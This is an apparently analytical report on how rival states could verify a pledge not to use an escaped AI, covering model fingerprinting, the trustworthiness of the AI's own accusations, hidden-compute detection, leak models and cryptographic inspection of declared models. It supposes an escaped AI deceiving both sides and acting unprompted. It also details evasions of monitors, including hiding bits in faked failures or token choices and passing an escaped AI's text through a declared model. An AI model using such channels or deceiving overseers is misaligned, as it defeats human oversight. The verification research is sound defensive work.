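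Other researchers have tried to identify the model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) compares ten open-weight models using 176 measurements of their encrypted traffic, and gives each model the same prompts so that the topic can't affect the comparison. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the average accuracy across models was 97.7%. Red would not know the prompts, and would need to tap the connection between Blue's officers and the AI. If the model runs in the officers' headquarters, that traffic may never leave the building.

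A second approach identifies the AI by its coding habits. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) studied 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) from five coding agents. A classifier using 41 features reached an average F1 score of 97.2%. But 65% of the pull requests came from OpenAI Codex, which was easy to recognise and dominated the average. The classifier found only 57% of the pull requests from Claude Code, the rarest of the five. An escaped AI would probably be rarer still in any collection that Red could assemble.

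A later study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), also tested what happens when an agent is missing from the training data. Given one pull request from an unfamiliar agent and one from a familiar agent, the method would rate the unfamiliar one as more foreign about 84% of the time. That would be useful to Red, which may have no samples of the escaped AI's work. But nearly all the information came from the agents' written descriptions of their changes, with little from the code, and an intruder on Red's network has no reason to write such descriptions.

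Crude cleaning does little to hide an agent's fingerprint. When Ghaleb removed agents' names, links and standard signatures from the text, the average F1 score fell by only 0.026. But a Blue officer who rewrote the descriptions in his own words would remove most of what the method relies on. Ghaleb's first study did not test deliberate imitation, or whether fingerprints last as developers update their agents.

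Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, may also make the model harder to identify. The ten models in the traffic benchmark included Qwen3-14B-Base and a version of Qwen3-14B retrained for science. If a method can tell such closely related models apart, retraining has changed the fingerprint, and Red might not recognise a retrained model from samples of the original. An AI that controls its own servers could retrain its copies at any time.

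Rare use also makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose Red's method flags 90% of the escaped AI's documents and 3% of those from approved models, and that the escaped AI wrote 10 of the 1,000 AI-written documents Red has captured. The method would flag 9 of those 10, along with about 30 of the 990 from approved models. Fewer than one in four flagged documents would have come from the escaped AI.

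When a provider has records, finding the exact text in them is much stronger evidence than any fingerprint. Anthropic found a post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's output word for word. Such a search could help Blue defend itself if Red accused it of using the escaped AI to write a captured order. Finding the same text in Blue's account with an approved chatbot would be good evidence that the escaped AI had not written it.

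### Who gave the order

Even if Red proves that Blue's soldiers used the escaped AI, Blue's cabinet may not have known. Rid and Buchanan mention an older case, the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which raised the question of whether the killer was an agent of the Serbian state. Officers linked to the head of Serbian military intelligence had helped arm the assassins. An Austrian official sent to investigate found no proof that Serbia's government was involved, but Austria-Hungary declared war two weeks later.

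What the AI received in return for its help gives Red some evidence of who authorised it. A colonel could run a model on a few machines without telling anybody, but he couldn't give it a large server farm without money and electricity that only a ministry controls. The more the AI received, the more likely it is that Blue's leaders knew. A small reward doesn't show that they were unaware, because a cabinet could also approve a small, cheap operation.

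Contractors make it easier for leaders to deny involvement. *Honing Cyber Attribution* suggests estimating how likely a state is to delegate hacking to outsiders in given conditions, and using that estimate to correct errors in technical investigations. This could help Red decide which explanations to take seriously, but it can't establish what happened in a particular case. Contractors may also exaggerate their connections. A team of Russian freelancers that used Claude to develop software for attack drones claimed funding from the defence ministry, among others, but Anthropic could not verify this.

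Someone who wants Red to blame Blue could plant evidence, for example by using the API key stolen from Blue's transport ministry or by imitating the habits of a coding agent that Blue is known to use. Provider records can sometimes expose a false identity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts originating in Russia that promoted a group that called itself an expert community based in Israel. Red should be most careful when all its evidence comes from things an outsider could have copied or stolen.

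The escaped AI might also act without any human order, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It could steal Red's fuel records and send them to a Blue intelligence officer as an anonymous tip. The officer would have received help without asking for it, perhaps without knowing its source. The lack of an order in Blue's files is only weak evidence that nobody gave one, since a minister can give an order in conversation.

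Red may have more success examining what Blue's leaders did once they knew about the AI. The International Court of Justice took this approach in its 1980 ruling on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. It held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation because Iran's leaders had approved it and kept it going, although it did not find that the state had directed the militants' original attack. Similarly, a Blue cabinet that learned about the AI and kept using its plans would have adopted the breach, whoever started it.

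Red doesn't always need to prove that Blue's leaders approved the AI use to establish a breach. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for its soldiers' official acts even if they disobeyed orders, but it is usually responsible for a private contractor's acts only if it instructed, directed or controlled them. Red and Blue could agree to a simpler rule in the pledge that makes each side responsible for anyone it pays. Proof that the leaders approved would still affect Red's response, because leaders who had been disobeyed might help shut the operation down.

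### What the AI's own word is worth

The escaped AI knows whether it has been helping Blue, so Red might ask it. The AI might also contact Red unprompted. None of the threat reports or attribution studies above considers how much Red should trust what the AI says. The argument below is based on the AI's possible incentives, and there is no real case to test it against.

The AI might truthfully accuse Blue because Blue stopped paying it, or because it wants to persuade Red that the pledge no longer holds, so that Red will accept its help too. A false accusation would serve that purpose just as well. An AI that helped both sides could also truthfully accuse each to the other to keep both dependent on it.

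An accusation from the AI is strong evidence only if the AI is much more likely to accuse a cheating Blue than an innocent one. Suppose Red thinks there is a 50% chance that Blue is cheating, and that the AI would accuse a cheating Blue 90% of the time and an innocent Blue 80% of the time. An accusation then raises Red's estimate only to about 53%.

An accusation from the AI could even count slightly in Blue's favour. An AI that wants more clients has a reason to protect its existing ones, because betraying them would deter others. If it would expose a real client 20% of the time but falsely accuse a faction that had refused it 40% of the time, an accusation should lower Red's estimate that Blue is a client from 50% to 33%. Red has no good way to tell which set of numbers is closer to the truth. A denial is no easier to interpret, because the AI might be protecting a client.

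Evidence that Red can check for itself is worth more than evidence it can't. But if the AI sent Red a copy of Blue's next order, and Blue's army then carried it out, Red would know only that the AI had access to Blue's plans, because the AI might have either written the order or stolen it. The location of a server farm that Blue's soldiers were guarding for the AI would be better evidence, because Red could photograph the site and the AI could not easily fake the guards. Even then, Red would have to rule out the possibility that the site was an ordinary military data centre.

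Agreement between copies of the AI would add very little, because the copies may share the same aims and have coordinated their answers. By comparison, the same story from ten human defectors who had never met would be fairly good evidence.

The AI could also be wrong without meaning to deceive. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings to the hackers directing it and sometimes made findings up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Newer models may do this less, but Red would still need to check a sincere confession.

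Red should therefore treat the AI's statements as suggestions about where to look. The two governments could agree in advance that neither will accuse the other on the AI's word alone, and that each will use the neutral embassy to pass on any accusation it receives. This would make it harder for the AI to destroy the pledge with a single message. Red would have a reason to delay passing on a message that located a server farm, because Blue could empty the site before Red photographed it.

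## Searching for hidden computers and the people who run them

Red could also look for the AI's machines itself, without waiting for someone to report their location. A model runs on chips, the chips need electricity and cooling, and somebody has to buy, install and repair them. Red can search for signs of all this without Blue's consent. Arms negotiators call satellites and similar monitoring tools "national technical means". According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), treaties from SALT I to New START authorised their use and barred each party from interfering with the other's.

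*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that do not need the suspect's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The paper considers two breaches, an unauthorised training run and an unauthorised data centre. Blue's general staff may want only advice from an existing model, so the value of these methods depends on how much computing that advice takes.

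### How many chips the help needs

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a unit for comparing other chips. Chips rarely run at their peak, so suppose that a training run achieves 40% of it and a model answering requests achieves 20%. A training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then needs

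10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The computing needed to run a trained model depends on how many tokens, or pieces of text, it reads and writes. A model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token performs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 per token. If fifty officers each use 2 million tokens a day, mostly in documents they give the model to read, the daily total is 100 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. One chip at 20% utilization performs 1.7 × 10^19 operations a day, so the officers need about 1.2 chips, or about 3.5 if they do all their work in the same eight hours.

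Blue would still probably use a standard server with eight chips, because the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, enough for a model with 500 billion total parameters stored at one byte each.

AI agents use far more computation. A thousand agents using 50 million tokens a day each would perform 10^22 operations a day, which takes nearly 600 chips.

The table's electricity figures are based on about one kilowatt per chip, from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Its prices are based on a 2025 cost of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

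| Task | Chips | Electricity | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model in 100 days | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | $900 million |
| Running 1,000 busy agents | about 580 | 0.6 megawatts | $18 million |
| Advising 50 officers | one server of 8 | 8 kilowatts | $250,000 |

These figures are rough, but the rows differ so much that the errors hardly matter. If the officers used ten times as many tokens, they would need 12 chips, or two servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for five years, the thousand agents will need about a tenth of the electricity.

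### Satellites, heat and electricity

A large data centre is easy to see from above. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps the industry, recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The largest it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site could be before these signs disappeared. A site with 10,000 chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

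Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10,000 chips and that detection gets much harder below that size. The estimate rests on one test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better with their own images, but nobody had tried to hide any of the sites in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state does conceal its data centres, nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

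Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because heat is harder to hide than a building. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that showed activity inside a large data centre in Texas owned by a bitcoin-mining company. Computers give off heat whatever they are calculating, so Red would still need other evidence that a hot building in Blue contained AI.

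Blue could put its computers underground or pump their heat into a lake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an underwater data centre would be hard to find using open sources and satellite images. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model. Blue's planning staff would not need anything that large. A server for fifty officers gives off about as much heat as four household fan heaters, so Blue could keep it in any of the army's many basements.

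Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do bitcoin mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Red would also have to steal the records or persuade a utility to share them, and Blue could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. The eight-chip server needs no special supply, since it draws about as much power as seven American homes.

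Satellites therefore give Red a fair chance of discovering that Blue is training a new AI or has built the escaped AI a 10,000-chip server farm as payment. They would probably miss the thousand agents and almost certainly miss the server that advises the general staff.

### Purchases and intercepted messages

Red can also track chips from the factory. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips and their memory, and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for data centres, because they think a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites, linked together, might do a training run that would otherwise need a single site of 100,000 chips.

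Tracking chips works best if it begins before anyone has a reason to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. That gives Red a rough upper limit on the size of any cluster Blue could be hiding, but a million chips would also be enough to fill 125,000 eight-chip servers.

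Customs records can reveal a sudden rise in imports, and banks can report unusual payments to chip suppliers. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state can respond by using older chips, making its own or buying through shell companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so Red has little hope of noticing eight chips, and $250,000 is trivial in a wartime budget. Blue may also have bought the server for some innocent purpose years before the pledge.

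Intercepting communications has a different weakness, which is that training and advice may both produce little traffic that Red can intercept. The heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, where Red can't intercept it, and Blue can disconnect the site from outside networks. Advice produces very little traffic. At about four bytes per token, the fifty officers' total daily use comes to 400 megabytes, less than an hour of high-definition video.

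Red will probably learn more from what people say to each other than from satellite images. A technician who phones a supplier about a failed chip, or an aide who asks why a basement needs guards, can reveal a server that satellites would miss.

### MIRI's proposal and the problem of cheating

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that building superintelligent AI with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty to stop such development, which the United States and China would lead. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires governments to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored site.

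Scher and colleagues based the figure of 16 partly on how long training would take. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires approval, and two years to reach the banned level. Few private individuals own that many. Another reason for choosing 16 was that smaller clusters would be even harder to find. Scher and colleagues think finding 10,000 chips would probably be fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding fewer than 100.

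Blue's eight-chip server is half the size at which monitoring would begin. On the assumptions above, a cluster of exactly 16 chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could advise nearly 700 officers. The thousand agents need about 36 times as many chips as the limit, but they can work separately, so Blue could spread them over 73 servers in 73 buildings. The draft counts machines as one cluster if a network joins them for a common task, so the arrangement might still breach it. To prove a breach, Red would have to find several of the servers and show that they were connected.

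Like other computing caps, the draft targets the building of new AI and deliberately lets people go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would also have to control inference, by more intrusive means, if somebody had already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, and Red and Blue are in that position now.

MIRI argues that a secret training project would need so many chips and people that it would be hard to hide, and that governments frightened of superintelligence would act firmly once they found it. This is its answer to the common objection that states would sign any such treaty and cheat. The draft treaty combines chip tracking with searches for existing stocks, short-notice inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Penalties begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project directly.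 Scher and colleagues accept that a government might undermine the search for chips on its own territory, so the draft also allows each power to use its own spies.

A state could cheat by dividing a training run among thousands of small clusters, each below the limit, and connecting them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this, which led MIRI to add a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per cluster. According to the simulation, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of cheating and requires five times as many clusters. The state would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that all of them would stay secret.

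This is a good argument about training, even though the simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments. But it assumes that cheating takes a large operation. Fifty officers sharing one server need only one site and perhaps two technicians, so the argument gives Red almost no reassurance about covert advice.

### Machines that Blue doesn't own

A search of Blue's territory would also miss any chips that Blue rented from a company in a third country, through a firm with no visible connection to its army. Red might photograph the data centre every day without learning that Blue uses it, since thousands of customers may share it. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it.

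A company that rents out computers is better placed to know who is using them. Rules requiring computing companies to check their customers' identities, as banks must, would help, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them. Scher and colleagues suggest that members of their proposed treaty could go further and forbid outsiders to rent chips at all. Either measure needs the cooperation of the country that hosts the machines.

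If the escaped AI runs on servers that it controls or has broken into, Blue doesn't even need to rent computers. It needs only a connection to the AI, so it has no chip purchases, cooling or electricity use to hide. Some of the servers might be in Red's own cities. If Red found one, it would learn more about the AI but would still have to show that Blue had been in contact with it.

If Blue compensated the AI with a server farm abroad, Red might find the site more easily. Blue would have to send money abroad to fund it, and the host country's officials and builders would know it existed.

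### How many people must know

As hidden computers get smaller, the people who know about them become relatively more important. Scher and colleagues rated methods by how well they would help one country check another. Their list no longer includes satellites and power monitoring for clusters of 100 chips, but they still rate whistleblowers, supply records and black-market monitoring as very useful for clusters of 16.

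A secret training programme might involve 5,000 people, including engineers, builders, electricians, buyers and guards. Getting covert advice from an AI could require only 20: a minister and a few aides, the chief of staff, some planners, two technicians and the guards. The fifty officers who use the system need not know the secret, because Blue could tell them that it was an approved model or that a team of human analysts was answering their questions. British intelligence did much the same early in the Second World War, when it disguised decrypted Enigma messages as reports from an invented agent called Boniface.

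The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a way to estimate how long a secret can last in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, would require an implausible number of people to stay silent. Let N be the number of people who know, p the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year, and t the time in years. The chance that the secret has come out is

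L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people stay silent for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one doesn't. The formula then treats that chance as a constant yearly rate of exposure.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He counted 30,000 people over six years for the American surveillance programme PRISM; 6,700 over 25 years for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and 500 over six years for a scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI case. At these values, each secret had an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

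The table applies the formula to Blue's two possible projects.

| Time and leak rate | 20 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| One year, lowest rate | 0.008% | 2% |
| One year, highest rate | 0.5% | 51% |
| Five years, lowest rate | 0.04% | 10% |
| Five years, highest rate | 2.4% | 97% |

Whether the large programme stays secret for five years depends almost entirely on which leak rate is right. The cell of 20 is very likely to stay secret that long at either rate, and Red's war may be over by then.

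### Objections to the leak model

Critics object that three cases are too few and that all three secrets came out. Secrets that people kept can't appear in such a sample, so the estimates of p may be too high. The estimate from PRISM, however, is probably too low, because Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency as knowing about the program, when many of them probably didn't. If only 1,000 knew, p would be about 30 times as high.

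Grimes's formula understates the chance of a leak when many people know the secret, because it treats the yearly chance of a leak as a rate. That chance can't exceed 1, so the formula's result for the first year can't exceed 63%, even if a million people know. For 5,000 people at the highest leak rate, the formula gives a 51% chance of a leak in the first year, while ordinary probability gives 71%. For 20 people, the two methods give nearly the same answer. If the number of people who know falls over time, the formula can also show a decrease in the chance that the secret has already come out, which is impossible.

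A single leak rate also probably doesn't apply to every group. About 10,000 people worked at or for Bletchley Park by the end of the war, and the public learned little about Ultra until the 1970s. At the FBI rate, exposure within five years would have been almost certain. The codebreakers had signed secrecy agreements and believed in the work, whereas the FBI scandal involved a chemist who thought his colleagues were doing wrong. Blue's cell might resemble either group, depending on whether its members think they are saving their country or giving an AI control of it.

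Grimes was also measuring public exposure, but Red needs only a private report. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow during the war, three decades before the public heard about them. A secret may be much more likely to reach a determined intelligence service than a newspaper.

### Helping people to talk

Red can try to raise the leak rate. For Red to have an even chance of hearing from at least one of Blue's 20 insiders within a year, each would need about a 3.4% chance of talking, roughly 140 times the FBI rate. Red is unlikely to reach that rate by waiting, but it might by finding out who maintains the server and approaching that person.

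A single insider can reveal the scale of a hidden programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

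People inform for money, out of conscience or because they resent their superiors. Some of Blue's insiders may also be afraid of the AI. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers under their proposed treaty because states would sign it only if fear of AI were already widespread. Wartime loyalty discourages informing, since a technician who reports a hidden server also helps the army shelling his town.

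Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards, legal protection, job security and secure anonymous channels for whistleblowers. They model the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money shared $83 million. Because a government might stop its staff from contacting anyone, they also suggest regular in-person interviews. Rivals at peace could agree to such interviews, but Red and Blue will not let each other question their planners during a war.

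The neutral embassy could take reports from both sides instead. A Blue technician could then reveal the server without giving Red's army its location, and the embassy could tell Red only that it had found credible evidence of a breach. The two governments could state in the pledge that such reports are lawful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to take part in a covert project, even on a superior's orders. A Blue officer could cite that declaration when refusing to help, though a government that has decided to cheat may ignore its own promises.

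The same paper suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepts. Blue could use them against officers who might approach the AI without permission. Stings are less useful across borders. Scher and colleagues warn that foreign stings would raise serious sovereignty problems and don't expect them to expose a project run by the state.

An informant's anonymity is hard to protect in a cell of 20. If Red accuses Blue of keeping a server in a basement that only five people know about, Blue has five suspects. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, was in Israeli custody before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison. Red would have to get its informant and their family out before using the information, and would then lose its source inside the cell.

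A large reward would also attract people with invented stories. The Securities and Exchange Commission limits this by paying only when a case ends in penalties, but a breach of the pledge carries no fine that Red could share with an informant. Red could instead offer a fixed sum for evidence it can check, such as a copy of the model's files or the serial numbers of the chips.

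## Inspecting declared AI systems without exposing military secrets

Suppose Red and Blue agree to a ceasefire, and each offers to show that its headquarters uses only the AI models it has declared. Blue's staff ask those models how much fuel the northern brigades have, which bridges will bear a tank, and what to do if the ceasefire fails. An inspector who read these questions to find out which model had answered them would also learn about Blue's war plans.

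### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

The access inspectors need to detect cheating can also expose military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe used this conflict to explain why states limited some weapons and not others, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it has prevented many arms agreements. If no level of access both deters cheating and keeps the inspected side secure, the two sides go on arming, even though a deal would leave both better off.

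Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a state keeps its promise not to arm if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

A secret attempt to arm costs k, succeeds with probability λ and is worth G if it succeeds. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. The other side can offer a reward of at most S for compliance, which the cheating side loses if the attempt is detected.

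Suppose k is 1, λ is 10%, G is 40 and S is 10, so the right-hand side is 3. If Red relies on spies who would detect an attempt 10% of the time, the left-hand side is 1.9 and Blue cheats. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 50%, the left-hand side rises to 5.5 and Blue complies. But if the inspectors also learn enough to make an attack on Blue worth 5 more to Red, Red needs 5 more from the deal to keep the peace. That leaves only 5 to offer Blue, so the left-hand side falls to 2.75 and the deal fails again.

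Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq was not hiding weapons, but other governments were never sure of that, and their doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited arms that each could monitor from outside, and they agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk was mild.

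A headquarters that uses AI is close to the worst case for inspection. The documents that intelligence officers give the model may identify a spy in Red's transport ministry. The location of the machines gives Red a target. Even a count of requests could show that Blue's planners had an unusually busy week.

Political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

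Engineers have proposed a way to reduce what the inspecting side learns. A machine that both sides have checked would examine Blue's records and report to Red only whether Blue passed.

### Declaring machines and models

Blue first declares a data centre with, say, 2,000 AI chips and lists the models it runs there. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises keeping AI machines away from sensitive sites where possible. If the data centre is 50 kilometres from Blue's headquarters, inspectors can examine it without going near the headquarters' map room.

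Blue then gives Red a hash of each model's file, as Mittelsteadt proposed for weapons software. The hash would reveal a later change to the file, but it doesn't show that the model is safe or that Blue used it to answer any particular question.

Attestation could connect the file to its use. Some chips check the software they load and use a built-in secret key to sign a statement of what they are running. Red could verify the signature remotely. However, Red would have to trust everyone who designed and made the chip, which Blue keeps on its own premises and may have manufactured. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Somebody could alter the silicon or swap the chip inside its package,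 and no later update would undo the change.

### Capturing the traffic

Red therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on Blue's chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the data passing through and sends Red only the hashes, while Blue keeps the data. If Red later picks a hash, Blue must produce the data behind it. Blue can't substitute a more innocent question and answer, because they would give a different hash.

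Optical splitters, passive components that divide a beam of light in two, let each side check the traffic without trusting the other's processors. One splitter gives Blue a copy of everything the gateway sends to Red, so Blue can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Another lets Red's equipment confirm that Blue hasn't altered the hashes on the way.

The gateway also has to remove places where Blue could hide a message. It overwrites spare fields in the data packets, some with random numbers. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the time between packets could also carry a code.

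Red can check a random sample of the hashes. If a fraction f of Blue's records is false, n checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 3,200 checks, Red has a 96% chance of catching Blue if one record in a thousand is false. But if Blue needs to falsify only three records in a million, that chance falls to about 1%.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They have simulated part of the design in software, but the full arrangement still needs testing on real equipment.

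Some hidden channels would remain. Blue controls when its machines appear to fail, and it can encode a message in the point at which a reply breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each such failure could carry up to 13 bits. At the failure rate they assume, Blue's 2,000 chips could fail about once a day without arousing suspicion. That is far too little data to smuggle out a model, but naming one week of the year takes fewer than 6 bits. If Blue secretly ran a copy of the escaped AI inside its declared data centre, it could use a single faked failure to send the general staff the AI's choice of week to attack.

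Red could look for a hidden program of that kind by measuring the data centre's electricity use and checking whether the declared work accounts for all of it. But advising fifty officers takes only about 1.2 chips, or 0.06% of Blue's total, which is too little for a power meter accurate to 1% to detect.

### Recomputing an answer

The next step is to test whether the declared model wrote the sampled answers. Harack and colleagues propose that the rivals create a data centre that both have verified, possibly in a neutral country, to run such tests without revealing the contents. Blue would send the sampled questions and answers there, along with its models. The facility would check each text against its hash and then recompute the answer.

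A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score. In a common method, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. If Blue has committed to the seed in advance, the facility can repeat the calculation and should get the same tokens.

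Suppose the declared model scores "Tuesday" at 2.1 and "Thursday" at 1.9, and the seed adds 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.4 and 2.8, so the model should write "Thursday". If Blue's record contains "Tuesday", the recorded token's total is 0.4 below Thursday's. An answer written by another AI would contain many such mismatches, some with much wider gaps.

The facility already has the whole answer, so it can calculate the scores at every position in parallel instead of generating the text again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says that this calculation is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.

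### Why honest machines disagree

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

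AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the machine processes together. A different order can change the results slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores higher, and every later token may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times, always taking its highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

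A checker can compare the model's internal calculations and allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes a method that records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer at regular intervals, because rounding affects large values less. The checker runs the model on the same text and counts how many of the 128 values differ by more than rounding should allow. The method accepts up to 38 such differences. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28, while a secretly altered prompt caused at least 67 and a different model at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues say slight retraining would be much harder to detect.

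Karvonen and colleagues point out a weakness in TOPLOC that is serious for Red's purpose. TOPLOC shows that the declared model could have processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. Blue could have the escaped AI write a plan, then run the finished plan through the declared model and record that model's internal values, and the record would pass.

DiFR's main method handles this with the shared seed. It measures how far each recorded token scores below the token that should have been selected, and averages this gap over many tokens. In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the method almost perfectly detected a heavily compressed copy of a model within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

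When honest runs of one model came from both Nvidia A100 and H200 chips, DiFR's basic score could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes, such as slightly more random word choice. It could detect them again when the checker's equipment matched the provider's. Red's task is easier in one respect, because it is looking for a different AI, not a slightly altered copy of the approved one. Text generated with the wrong seed, which is a closer imitation than another AI's text would be, was detectable after 100 to 500 tokens, though a three-line order might contain only 60.

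A cheat could also run the declared model but choose between almost equally likely tokens to spell out a hidden message. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied this as a way to steal a model through its answers. In a model with 30 billion parameters, recomputation cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. The main text gives the false alarm rate as 0.01%, while the abstract gives it only as below 1%. Cankaya and colleagues convert the remaining capacity to about 0.1 bits per token. That is a strong defence against theft, but 60 tokens could still carry about 6 bits, enough to specify the week of an offensive.

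### False alarms over many inspections

Blue would almost immediately fail a test that counted a single mismatched token as a breach, because rounding causes mismatches even in honest answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model.

Even a good test produces false alarms if Red repeats it often enough. With a false alarm rate of 1% per inspection and one inspection a week, an honest Blue would have a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year. Coe and Vaynman's model omits this problem because it assumes that monitoring never flags an honest state.

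Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues limit the risk over the whole series of checks by keeping a running score that starts at 1. An answer with a suspicious mismatch raises the score, and an answer without one lowers it or leaves it unchanged. They count wide gaps separately from narrow ones, because rounding seldom reverses a wide gap. They raise an alarm when the score reaches 200.

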